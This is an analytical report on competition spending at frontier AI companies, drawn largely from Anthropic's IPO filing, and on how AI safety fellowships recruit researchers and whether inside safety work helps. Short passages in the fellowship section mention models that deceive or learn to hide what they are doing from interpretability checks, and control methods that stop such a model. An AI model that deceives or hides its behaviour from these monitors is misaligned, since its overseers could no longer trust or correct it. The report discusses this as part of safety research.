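These counts show that companies compete for rankings, but they don't measure how much work that competition takes. Twenty-seven variants could come from a few engineers changing the last stage of training, or from several teams pursuing different ideas. Companies may also care less about Arena now that businesses buy models to write software and do office work.

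### Twenty-nine new laboratories

Some well-known researchers have left large companies to start their own. Akshita Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 such laboratories, which were founded over two years and had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published code.

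These laboratories have few products, so it is hard to accuse them of spending most of their effort on marketing, but it also means that few customers have benefited so far. The published code, often a research demonstration, may help other researchers, but almost half of the laboratories had not released any.

A new laboratory duplicates existing work if it rebuilds the usual software for training large models in order to train another one, and it adds little until it overtakes a competitor. Pursuing an approach that the frontier companies have neglected may be a good use of talent, even if it will probably fail. Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model favours spreading able people among fields, but founding a new company may only spread them among employers in the same field.

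Some of these laboratories market themselves partly on safety. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says its only goal and product is a safe superintelligence. According to Singh, it has raised $8 billion, including $5 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia. It also intends to advance AI capabilities, so it would be misleading to count its whole staff as either safety researchers or competitors.

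### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic filed its share registration in October and amended it several times. The table covers the first half of 2026, when operating expenses were about $17.0 billion. Tom's Hardware estimated the research figure, and the range for marketing and advertising follows from figures that Digiday took from the filing.

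| Spending by Anthropic, January to June 2026 | Amount | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for serving paying customers | $2.38bn | 14% |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | at least $5.93bn | at least 35% |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | $3.17bn | 19% |
| Marketing and advertising alone | $0.27bn to $0.47bn | 2% to 3% |

The third row makes marketing look much more important than it is. Most of the $3.17 billion went to cloud companies that resell Claude, whose fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year, leaving at most $470 million for everything else in the category. Marketing and advertising costs rose by $273 million over the same period, so they were at least that much.

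Even so, Anthropic's advertising spending grew from $33m in 2024 to $147m in 2025, which was more than the language app Duolingo spent on all its sales and marketing that year. Anthropic expects to spend more on its brand as competition increases. The category may also leave out most of the cost of Anthropic's sales staff, since reseller fees and advertising account for nearly all of the category's increase. Many of Anthropic's job openings are in sales, so advertising spending alone understates how many people work on winning customers.

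Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell its models and also compete with it. Some of the money Anthropic spends to reach customers therefore goes to its competitors as reseller fees. The fees pay for a service as well as for an advantage over other AI companies, since a customer who already uses Amazon's cloud may value being able to buy Claude there.

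Compute became an even larger expense for Anthropic over the summer. *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (CNN Chile, 2026) reports that compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of the company's $34.5 billion in operating expenses in the nine months to September. Anthropic spent more on them in the third quarter than in the first half of the year. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter spending went on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead. The extra cost reflects a shortage, and some of it is a transfer to the chips' owners.

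Some of the spending outside customer service isn't rivalry either. Anthropic recorded $2.1 billion of costs for its donation programme over the nine months, several times what it probably spent on advertising.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Revenue over the previous twelve months was more than $6.6m per employee, which helps explain how the company can outbid charities for researchers. But accounts do not show how engineers divide their time. An engineer could make training more efficient, match a competitor's feature and fix a security flaw in the same week, and her salary would appear in the accounts the same way for all three.

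Compute is no easier to divide by purpose. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company does not disclose how it splits them between training, research and serving. The $5.93 billion may include both safety experiments and experiments meant to overtake OpenAI. Records of who wrote which code would not help much, since Claude wrote about 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September.

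### Safety as a reason to buy

Safety is also part of how Anthropic competes. In December 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, said at an event held by WIRED magazine that no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that its legal form, which requires it to balance profit with a public benefit, is "consistent with our commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility".

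If buyers prefer safer models, competition can reward safety research. A bank that fears leaking customers' data may pay extra for a model that resists manipulation, and rival developers then have to make their own models more secure. Some of the private return to this research comes from taking customers from rivals, but the public still gains from the better security. However, competition rewards only the safety improvements that buyers can observe.

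Anthropic admits that a reputation for safety may not protect it. It warned investors that the public may judge AI companies alike, "regardless of differences in our approach or conduct", according to Digiday. A serious accident at one company could then hurt the others, and careless companies would share the benefit of careful companies' caution. This reduces the reward for being careful and gives careful companies more reason to advertise that they are.

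Safety also requires sacrifices that a company would not make for marketing alone. Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had tried to sound like a normal company in the filing by playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted its claim that it will lose to competitors unless it manages to use AI to improve AI. On that view, Anthropic has commercial reasons both to promote safety and to speed up capability research.

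Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that when Anthropic's shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised more work on checking that its systems are safe, saying the company's talent "will need to be directed, even more so than it has already," toward it. He did not say how much of that talent does this work now, so nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether the proportion rises.

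### What users gain from the rivalry

Work that earns a company revenue by taking customers from a competitor, known as business stealing, can still be useful. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a service worth $130 to her, then switches to a competitor that charges $110 for one worth $180. The first company loses $100, nearly all of what the competitor receives. But the customer's gain rises from $30 to $70, and neither company's accounts record it. Such gains can be very large in a market with frequent upgrades.

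Historical evidence supports this argument. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. An important reason was that competition stopped innovators from charging what their inventions were worth.

AI prices have also fallen quickly. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance on several tests was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. More recently, Anthropic told investors that a task cost about 40% less with its Opus 5.5 model than with Opus 5, and that typical work cost about 25% less with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5.

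Rivalry was only one cause of these price cuts. Chips and software also became more efficient, and Anthropic said it had preserved its profit margins. Tom's Hardware estimated that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier, so competition had not forced prices down to the cost of serving customers. Still, a monopolist would have had less reason to pass on its savings, and Anthropic also has to pay for research out of that margin.

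Methods spread between competitors even when their inventors don't want them to. Researchers change employers, and some companies publish their work. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 reasoning model, and teams elsewhere soon reproduced parts of the method. Companies can also train their models on a better model's answers. Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and these probably include AI companies doing this, according to a Barron's article carried by Mint (2026). On nine months' revenue, those percentages amount to about $1.7–2.3 billion, though other violations account for some of it.

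Having several companies also protects users against one company's mistakes. If only one organisation could build advanced models, its failed ideas would delay everybody, and dissatisfied customers would have nowhere else to go. Work that looks duplicated in hindsight may have been sensible when nobody knew which approach would succeed.

These gains can reverse the conclusion about the engineer in the earlier example, who added $2.0m to her employer's profit but seemed to be worth only $0.5m to society. If customers gained another $0.9m and other companies learned $0.8m worth of new methods from it, the total would be $2.2m, slightly more than the private return. More generally, her work is worth less to society than to her employer only if

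business taken from rivals + harm to third parties > gains to customers + technology spillovers

A method that spreads to five competitors may lower prices for everyone, but it may also bring forward the date at which all five can build something nobody can control. For someone worried about that danger, the spillover that makes corporate research valuable on average would add to the harm. Someone who thinks the danger is remote can reasonably conclude that users are getting a very good deal from the race.

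### What can be bounded, and what would settle the rest

Advertising accounts for little of the effort in AI. At Anthropic, marketing and advertising made up between 1.6% and 2.8% of operating expenses in the first half of 2026. Some of that spending helped people find useful products, so the wasted share could be below even 1.6%. Moving the whole advertising budget to safety research would buy a lot of compute but free few people able to do the research.

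A generous upper estimate of the share of Anthropic's operating expenses that goes into rivalry counts all sales, marketing and partnership costs, plus all the compute used for training, research and internal work. That comes to at least 54%, before counting researchers' pay. But it assumes that nobody outside Anthropic benefits from its researchers' work, which is clearly false. The true share could therefore be anywhere from a few percent to close to half, and public accounts cannot narrow the range much. Anthropic also has fewer products for the general public than Google or Meta, so its marketing share may be unusually low.

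AI spending is so large that even a small share going to rivalry matters. Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2026 were nearly seven times the yearly prize that Aquilina and colleagues estimated for high-frequency trading worldwide. If 15% of those expenses had gone into pure rivalry, Anthropic alone would have spent more on it than that entire prize.

The most useful disclosure would be an independently audited yearly breakdown of technical staff time and compute by project, using definitions shared by all frontier companies. It would distinguish between new research, work to match features competitors had already released, tuning for public rankings, safety research and customer service. It would also include abandoned projects, AI's closest equivalent to the failed messages in the London trading data. Companies would object that competitors could learn their plans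 from it, but totals published a year late would reveal little.

Anthropic must already have some of this information, because it had to divide its compute between customers and research to prepare its accounts. Staff time would be harder to classify. An engineer who makes training 10% cheaper may be helping the company overtake a rival, lower its prices and fund more safety experiments at the same time.

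Such a breakdown would show how the effort is divided, but not what each part is worth. To estimate business stealing, economists would also need customer records showing how much of a company's new revenue came from people who had previously paid a competitor, and how much those people would have spent on AI anyway. Cloud companies that resell several developers' models, such as Amazon and Microsoft, hold some of these records and could let researchers study them without identifying any customer.

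## How are people recruited into AI safety work, and does recruitment succeed?

Charities and governments can rarely outbid a frontier company for an established researcher, so most recruitment into AI safety targets people early in their careers, usually through fellowships. These programmes have multiplied so fast that in 2026 they probably trained more people than the whole field employed in 2025. Recruiters know much less about how many of those people would have gone into safety work anyway.

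### What recruiters compete against

Frontier companies pay their permanent researchers partly in shares, which makes it hard for outsiders to know what an offer is worth. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few senior people had offers on that scale. Temporary posts are easier to compare because employers publish the terms.

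Business Today reports that Anthropic's STEM fellowships, for scientists and engineers, will pay $100,000 to $167,000 for four months from January 2027. Anthropic's older Fellows Program funds newcomers to do research on safety, security and several other subjects. It pays $3,850 a week in the United States and £2,310 in Britain, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Pivotal, a nine-week safety fellowship in London, pays £6,000 to £8,000 plus £2,000 for travel and accommodation, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. The UK AI Security Institute advertised research posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on seniority.

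| Post | Published pay | Rate for a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic STEM fellow | $100,000–167,000 for four months | $300,000–500,000 |
| Anthropic fellow, United States | $3,850 a week | about $200,000 |
| Anthropic fellow, Britain | £2,310 a week | about £120,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute researcher | £65,000–145,000 a year | £65,000–145,000 |
| Pivotal fellow | £6,000–8,000 for nine weeks | £35,000–46,000 |

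A newcomer on Anthropic's London fellowship earns as much as senior staff at the UK institute, and about three times what Pivotal pays. The STEM fellowships pay even more, partly because they require a doctorate and professional experience. Technical non-profits in Berkeley, where many company researchers live, usually pay six-figure salaries but can't offer shares.

Compute budgets vary as much as pay. Anthropic gives each fellow about $15,000 of compute a month, while Pivotal offers £2,500 or more for the whole nine weeks. Yet neither Anthropic's fellows nor OpenAI's get the main research advantage of working at a frontier company. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public APIs available to any paying customer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI's fellows get API credits but no access to internal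 systems. Both groups do get a mentor inside the company and a well-known name on their CV.

The UK institute competes for researchers by offering them the chance to test some AI models before companies release them. That may appeal more than salary to researchers who want to find dangerous behaviour before the public encounters it. Like Baumol's Romans, researchers may give up money for standing, but the desire for standing can also draw them to a company whose model is getting a lot of attention.

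Eligibility rules exclude some candidates regardless of ability, which shrinks an already small pool. Anthropic is not sponsoring visas for the STEM fellowships, so applicants must already have the right to work in the United States. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

### Courses, fellowships, grants and government posts

The largest programmes began small. In June 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, granted $316,000 to what is now MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), according to Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund. MATS was then an eight-week programme that paired promising researchers with mentors. Several hundred people have since taken part.

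*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* sorts the programmes into three stages of readiness. Introductory courses, such as BlueDot's, come first and admit almost anyone who is serious. Next are programmes that give people a first research project under a mentor, such as SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. The third stage has the most competitive programmes, which are MATS, the fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Astra, run by the Berkeley non-profit Constellation. The writer placed the programmes with Claude's help and admits that the placements are partly guesswork. Admission criteria also differ within a stage, so someone Astra turns down may suit MATS.

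Other organisations support the field without choosing individual trainees. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, describes its workshops, competitions and student resources in *Field Building Projects*. It also has a compute cluster, which may help researchers who lack a frontier company's chips more than another course would.

Most of the charitable money comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. In autumn 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new safety organisations. According to *Open Thread 451*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, founders can get up to $2m to develop an idea and up to $20m to build an organisation. If none of it were spent on compute, $20m would pay 20 researchers $250,000 a year for four years.

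Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, has estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, and says they pass up promising proposals because they don't have time to assess them. When one foundation supplies most of the money, a proposal that doesn't fit its limits may have no other source of funding.

Some new organisations recruit from neighbouring fields instead of training students. The same blog post reports that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by September 2027. Established mathematicians bring skills that a short fellowship cannot teach. But researchers' work usually gets worse when they change fields, and these mathematicians will need someone to tell them which problems matter.

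Governments hire directly, as the UK institute does, or take people from programmes such as Horizon and TechCongress, which place technically trained people in Washington offices. Perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy work on AI. Most of the jobs are in a few capitals, and they call for experience of how government works, which newcomers mainly get by working in government.

### One application to MATS

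*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) records how long one applicant spent on each step of applying to the winter 2026 round of MATS. The general application took four hours and required two references. The applications to particular mentors that followed took another 13 hours. A timed programming test took two hours, and a trial task for one mentor took three. The applicant spent 22 hours in total and received no offer.

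The account puts MATS's acceptance rate at about 5–8%, though the higher figure, for this round, is hearsay. If every applicant worked as long as this one, applicants would together spend 275–440 hours for each place. The real figure is lower because many people drop out or fail at the first step. The work also isn't all wasted, since this applicant reused answers for other programmes that asked similar questions.

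Successful applicants agree on a project with their mentor, unless the application already settled one. Pivotal's fellows usually write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. OpenAI expects a paper, benchmark or dataset. In Anthropic's earlier cohorts, more than 80% of fellows produced a paper or other public work, which gives employers better evidence of ability than a CV.

Even then, a permanent job may be a long way off. Applications for OpenAI's 2026 programme closed on May 3, with decisions promised by July 25. The programme started on September 14 and ends on February 5, 2027. About 70% of Pivotal's recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months. Someone who followed a programme like OpenAI's with a six-month extension would be looking for a permanent job 15 months after applying. Extensions keep promising researchers in the field, but they are grants and shouldn't be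 counted as jobs.

### Where the success figures come from

Advocates and critics of these programmes both cite acceptance rates below 3%, which would make many fellowships harder to get into than an Ivy League university. The research behind that figure was still unpublished in May 2026. The figure also measures acceptances per application rather than per person. Someone who applies to eight programmes, each with a 3% chance of success, would have a 22% chance of getting into at least one if the decisions were independent. Strong candidates tend to do well everywhere, so the decisions aren't independent, but a persistent applicant's chance is still well above 3%.

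Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a programme is full. The unfilled places suggest that these fellowships run short of applicants they consider good enough, or of time to find them. A programme with thousands of applications can spend only minutes on each. Even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes probably turn away some people who would have done excellent work.

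The forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships in 2026 also has no public count to support it, but it is plausible if it includes part-time programmes. SPAR alone listed 137 projects for spring 2026, which would mean about 400 participants in one round if each project took three people. More than a tenth of alumni in one dataset had done another fellowship, so adding up the graduates of each programme counts some people more than once.

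The most encouraging figure comes from MATS, which reports that about 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field. A rougher count across several programmes also came out near 80%, but the person who compiled it has said that he judged cases by eye, without a formal definition of working in AI safety.

The 80% figure for MATS's earlier alumni cannot simply be applied to everyone who finishes a fellowship in 2026. Those alumni were fewer, and they came through one of the most selective programmes. If 80% of 2,250 graduates found full-time safety work, they would add 1,800 people to a technical field of roughly 1,000 FTEs. At the 21–26% annual growth McAleese estimated, the field would have room for only 210 to 260 more people in a year, plus replacements for anyone who left. Some graduates will go into policy, and others will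 return to university and look for work later. But unless hiring speeds up enormously, most of the 2026 graduates will not be in a full-time safety job soon after they finish.

### What a comparison group would show

Even a perfectly measured retention rate wouldn't be the counterfactual impact of a fellowship. MATS selects people who are able and already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have found a way in without it. The effect on careers is

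share of fellows in safety work − share of equally promising non-fellows in safety work

Suppose 80% of one programme's fellows stay in AI safety, but 70% of all its fellows would have entered the field anyway. The programme changed the careers of 10 in every 100 fellows. Another programme recruits physicists who have never thought about AI safety. Only 50% of them stay, but 15% would have entered the field anyway, so the programme changed 35 careers in every 100. A funder who compared only retention rates would choose the first programme, even though the second changed more careers.

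Programmes often rely on weaker evidence. In *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024*, PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, claims significant counterfactual impact on one fellow because his move into AI safety research "may not have otherwise happened". That may well be true, but one case can't show how often the fellowship has this effect.

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* brings together public profiles of more than 600 alumni, from over 200 at MATS to 11 at the smallest programme. The dataset can show where fellows went and which programmes led to which employers. The project lists retention after one, two and three years as a question for others to work on, along with counterfactual impact, which it calls the "Golden Egg". A list of fellows cannot be used to measure counterfactual impact, however large it grows, because it includes nobody who missed out on a fellowship.

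Programmes could test whether recruitment succeeds by tracking their own applicants. Most programmes score applicants, and those just above the cut-off differ little from those just below. A programme could admit its strongest candidates, reject the weakest, draw lots among those in the middle, and follow the winners and losers of the draw for three years. Since selection predicts later performance only moderately well, choosing by lot among near-equals should lower the quality of those admitted only slightly. A programme that refuses to use a lottery could still compare people on either side of its cut-off, much as Myers compared equally good grant proposals that had different luck.

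The study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share working in safety, and about 290 in each group for a rise from 70% to 80%. One programme would rarely have enough borderline applicants, so several would have to pool their results over two or three years.

The organisers would need to define safety work before they saw any outcomes, and to record hours as well as job titles. Whoever classifies the jobs shouldn't know which people were fellows. Applicants who lose the draw but join other fellowships should stay in the comparison group. The study would then measure the effect of adding one more fellowship place to a field that already has many, which is the decision a funder faces. The organisers would also have to follow up with people who stop answering emails, because alumni who left the field have the least reason to reply.

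A lottery would still not show whether a fellow took a post that another good candidate would otherwise have filled. If she did, her career has changed, but the field has gained little. To find out, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead, or whether they would have left the post empty.

### Trained juniors and unfilled posts

Employers in AI safety say they cannot find people, while hundreds of fellows cannot find jobs. Both can be true. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that experienced researchers are so scarce that organisations can supervise few people, so they hire only juniors who can already work independently.

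Suppose a team has six junior researchers and two senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors. A funder offers money for four more people. The team can't supervise anyone else without a third senior researcher, so it advertises for one. Two hundred recent fellows apply, but none has the experience needed. The post stays open, the money goes unspent, and the fellows conclude that the field doesn't need them.

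A new hire can slow a team down at first. If she takes five hours of a senior researcher's week and saves him three, the team loses two hours a week until she improves. A large company can absorb that loss for a year, but many of the tiny organisations on McAleese's list can't.

More junior fellowships will not quickly fix the shortage of mentors, because a graduate needs years to learn to direct other people's research. Fellowships also take up the time of the few mentors available. Freeman and Van Reenen argue for funding younger researchers, who have longer to use what they learn, but this argument is weaker when nobody has time to teach them. Higher pay for senior researchers will not help much either if safety organisations mainly hire them from one another, for the reason Goolsbee gave.

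Hiring research managers may be a quicker way to ease the shortage of people who can direct research, because a good manager of researchers need not be an outstanding researcher. Someone who has run engineering teams for ten years could keep projects on schedule and help junior researchers with their careers, while the few people able to set the scientific direction do so. Organisations also struggle to find heads of operations, because experienced candidates tend not to know or care much about AI safety and the committed ones tend to be young.

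Pay and status in AI safety worsen the field's shortage of founders and organisers. Leading a company usually brings higher pay and status than working in it, but a founder or director in AI safety may get no more pay or status than a technical researcher, while taking on more risk. Fellowships also select mostly for research ability, so talented organisers have fewer ways into the field.

A few newer programmes aim at experienced people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency, which gives established technical leaders paid research placements of six weeks to six months, and M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. Security is a sensible place to start because nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board have asked for information security skills, and a security engineer can protect a model's files without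 first learning a new field.

### Borrowing researchers from consulting firms

IT consulting firms are another possible source of experienced people. They already lend staff to clients for months at a time, so a funder could buy their work without persuading anyone to resign. In *How much technical talent is there?*, a study funded by Coefficient Giving, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many machine learning researchers these firms employ and whether they could do safety work.

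Researchers screened 2,121 organisations and kept the 403 that offered machine learning services, which together had 3.27 million employees. They used keyword filters and language models to judge LinkedIn profiles. Their central estimate was 1,121 people with strong research skills in machine learning, with an 80% confidence interval of 252 to 3,165. They detected nobody who qualified in 126 of the firms.

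The interval is wide because screening is unreliable when the people sought are rare. In tests, the method caught 79% of the people whom human reviewers had judged to be researchers and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the others. Suppose 1,000 of 3 million employees are researchers. The method would find 790 of them but also flag about 222,000 other people, so only about one flagged profile in 280 would belong to a researcher. Schons and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model, so the estimate depends heavily on how common they assumed such researchers to be. The model failed badly on Anthropic, where it put the number of machine learning researchers at 9 out of 2,000 staff. Schons and colleagues explain that they had tuned it for consulting firms and had no language model assessments of Anthropic's staff.

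The work trial is more persuasive, though small. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half of them outside the group of 403, and 20 applied. Eight did the trial in July and August 2025. Each had three days to write code that makes a model forget dangerous knowledge in stages, and to fit it into an existing set of tests. Three firms scored above 90% and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each tried the same task eight times and scored between 30% and 40%, but much stronger models have since replaced both.

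The trial shows that some people outside the field can carry out a difficult, well-defined safety task with almost no preparation. The pass rate of five out of eight can't be generalized to all consulting firms, because these firms wanted the contract and had got through the application process.

Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, apart from two firms that did the trial for free. Over a 2,000-hour year, that is $90,000 to $700,000 a person, so the cheapest firms charge less than a non-profit would pay an employee, and the most expensive cost more than most employees. Society may lose little when these consultants are diverted to safety work. Hiring one who would otherwise have built a sales forecast for a retailer doesn't take anyone from another safety team, and the contract can end when the work does.

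However, consultants do not remove the shortage of senior people. Even the best firms wanted someone from outside, such as an experienced alignment researcher, to choose the goals and take responsibility for the research direction. Consultants can multiply what such a person gets done if she has time to write clear specifications. This arrangement is better suited to building tests and tools than to working on problems that nobody yet knows how to state.

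### Which problems recruits learn to work on

Fellowships select research topics as well as people, so the projects they offer affect what the next generation of researchers will know. In December 2026, Pranjal Garg gathered the public lists of projects and mentors from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp for *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, and labelled each entry by theme. He treats each project as a bet on what will matter, and the whole list as a picture of the field's priorities.

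A tally of projects by tag can include the same project more than once. One SPAR project from spring 2026 looks inside a model for signs of deception and stops the model before it acts. SPAR tags it as alignment, mechanistic interpretability and AI control (limiting the damage a model can do even if its aims are bad), so it would be counted three times. Project lists also show what mentors want to supervise, which isn't necessarily what the field most needs. People qualify as mentors through work they did several years ago, so fellowships tend to repeat the field's earlier choices.

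Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, shows what can go wrong. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes how researchers first hoped that each artificial neuron would stand for one concept, such as a cat. That failed, but in 2023 they had some success matching concepts to combinations of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A thousand neurons contain nearly 500,000 such pairs, so a network can represent far more concepts than it has neurons. Smaller AI systems could then search for the combinations automatically.

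Tens of millions of dollars followed, but by 2024–25 the results were disappointing. Methods that worked on tiny models failed on real ones. Teams that mapped the same model got different maps. A combination that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text that was just solemn, or that had no obvious connection with religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

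In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had largely given up on complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. The team now picks problems that directly obstruct safe advanced AI, prefers those where its own skills give it an advantage, and tests its progress by experiment. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days that full understanding was still a realistic goal.

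The case for the pragmatic approach is that a team finds out quickly when it is wrong. It can test whether a method for catching lies beats a simple alternative, while a team mapping a model can work for years without knowing whether its map is accurate. But simple methods may stop working on a model that has learned to hide what it is doing, and detecting that might require a deeper understanding of the model. If that understanding takes ten years to develop, some researchers need to start working on it well before it is useful.

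How many people already work on each approach matters more to a recruiter than which side is right. A fashionable research topic can attract too many able people, as the larger industry does in Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny's model. A tenth mentor in a popular area probably adds less than the first in a neglected one, unless the area is neglected because it's a bad idea. A recruiter can't find that out by counting projects.

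People trained on an abandoned method keep some of what they learned. A fellow who spent 2024 mapping combinations of neurons can still run experiments on language models, a skill many pragmatic projects need. Mentors could reduce the risk of wasted training by teaching fellows to compare any new technique with the simplest alternative. Such comparisons would also have exposed the problems with the neuron maps sooner.

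Some fellowships at companies with a reputation for safety involve no safety research. Anthropic's STEM fellows will build datasets, simulations and tests of hard scientific problems to help Claude plan experiments, interpret data and identify its own blind spots. More than 20 people took part in a pilot in 2026, and their work now informs how Anthropic trains Claude. Judged by its purpose, most of this is capability research. It could benefit safety indirectly, since a model that recognises the limits of its knowledge is less likely to mislead a scientist. A better scientific assistant could also help safety researchers, though it would help other researchers just as much.

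Anthropic's other fellowships cover more than safety. The Fellows Program has safety and security tracks, but it also trains people in reinforcement learning and in making large AI systems run efficiently. Conceptual Reasoning fellows, recruited from subjects such as philosophy and law, will test and train Claude on questions with no single checkable answer. This might improve Claude's judgement about right and wrong, or it might only make Claude a better adviser. A survey of alumni that counted everyone at Anthropic as working in AI safety would count all of these fellows.

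## Does a safety researcher inside a competing AI company reduce the danger?

Frontier AI companies are obvious employers for people finishing AI safety fellowships because they have money, chips and the newest models. A safety researcher who joins one may make its models less dangerous, but her work may also help the company sell those models, recruit staff and justify continuing to compete.

### Why people join and why they stay away

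One reason to join is early access to new models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research, argued in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that this access could matter even at a careless company. He imagined a rushed developer where only about ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. They can't stop the company, but they can install safeguards that need few resources and don't get in their colleagues' way, whereas outsiders can only design them.

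Employees can also put pressure on their employer. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote in November 2026 that staff, journalists and campaigners had together achieved a remarkable amount with modest effort. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing and partly because the companies fear losing talent they need.

Another argument for joining is that someone less careful would otherwise take the job. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described people reasoning this way about whole companies. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said researchers can see the hazards but continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

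Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Staying is consistent with those views if he thinks his team lowers that chance by more than the rest of Anthropic's work raises it.

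The main argument against joining is that safety work can also advance a company's capabilities. Even Mowshowitz, who wants the companies to shift resources into safety, writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that he expects the shift to bring wider adoption and more sales. He considers this a benefit for everyone, but someone who thinks today's sales fund a more dangerous model next year would consider it harmful.

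A safety team also improves the company's reputation, which helps it recruit people for other work. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly because Anthropic was known for taking safety seriously, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He worked on pretraining, which makes models more powerful. Since he came from a rival, his move added no one to the industry's workforce, but a recruit from outside would have added to capability research.

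Finally, working for a company may make a researcher less willing to speak openly. Mowshowitz reports that former employees discuss the risk of extinction more freely than current ones, who face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission. 80,000 Hours (2026) lists new clauses "gagging staff" among the companies' failings that autumn. However, two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon's post in agreement, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

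### A test for one post

These arguments can be put into a simple sum. Let s be the harm a researcher's safety work prevents, c the capability her work adds, and w the harm done by each unit of added capability. The value of her work is

s − w × c

The difference she makes is this value minus the corresponding value for whoever would otherwise have held the post. All numbers in the table are invented, and w is 2.

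| Researcher | What happens without her | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|
| s = 10, c = 3, value 4 | Post stays empty, value 0 | +4 |
| s = 10, c = 3, value 4 | s = 8, c = 2.4, value 3.2 | +0.8 |
| s = 10, c = 3, value 4 | s = 9, c = 1, value 7 | −3 |
| s = 10, c = 6, value −2 | Post stays empty, value 0 | −2 |
| s = 10, c = 6, value −2 | s = 4, c = 6, value −8 | +6 |

In the second row, the replacement does the same mix of work slightly less well, so accounting for this changes the size of her effect but not its sign. The sign changes in the third row, where she does useful work but keeps out someone whose work would have fewer side effects, and in the fifth, where her work is harmful overall but her replacement's would be worse. In general, the sign changes only if the replacement's value has the same sign as hers and is further from zero.

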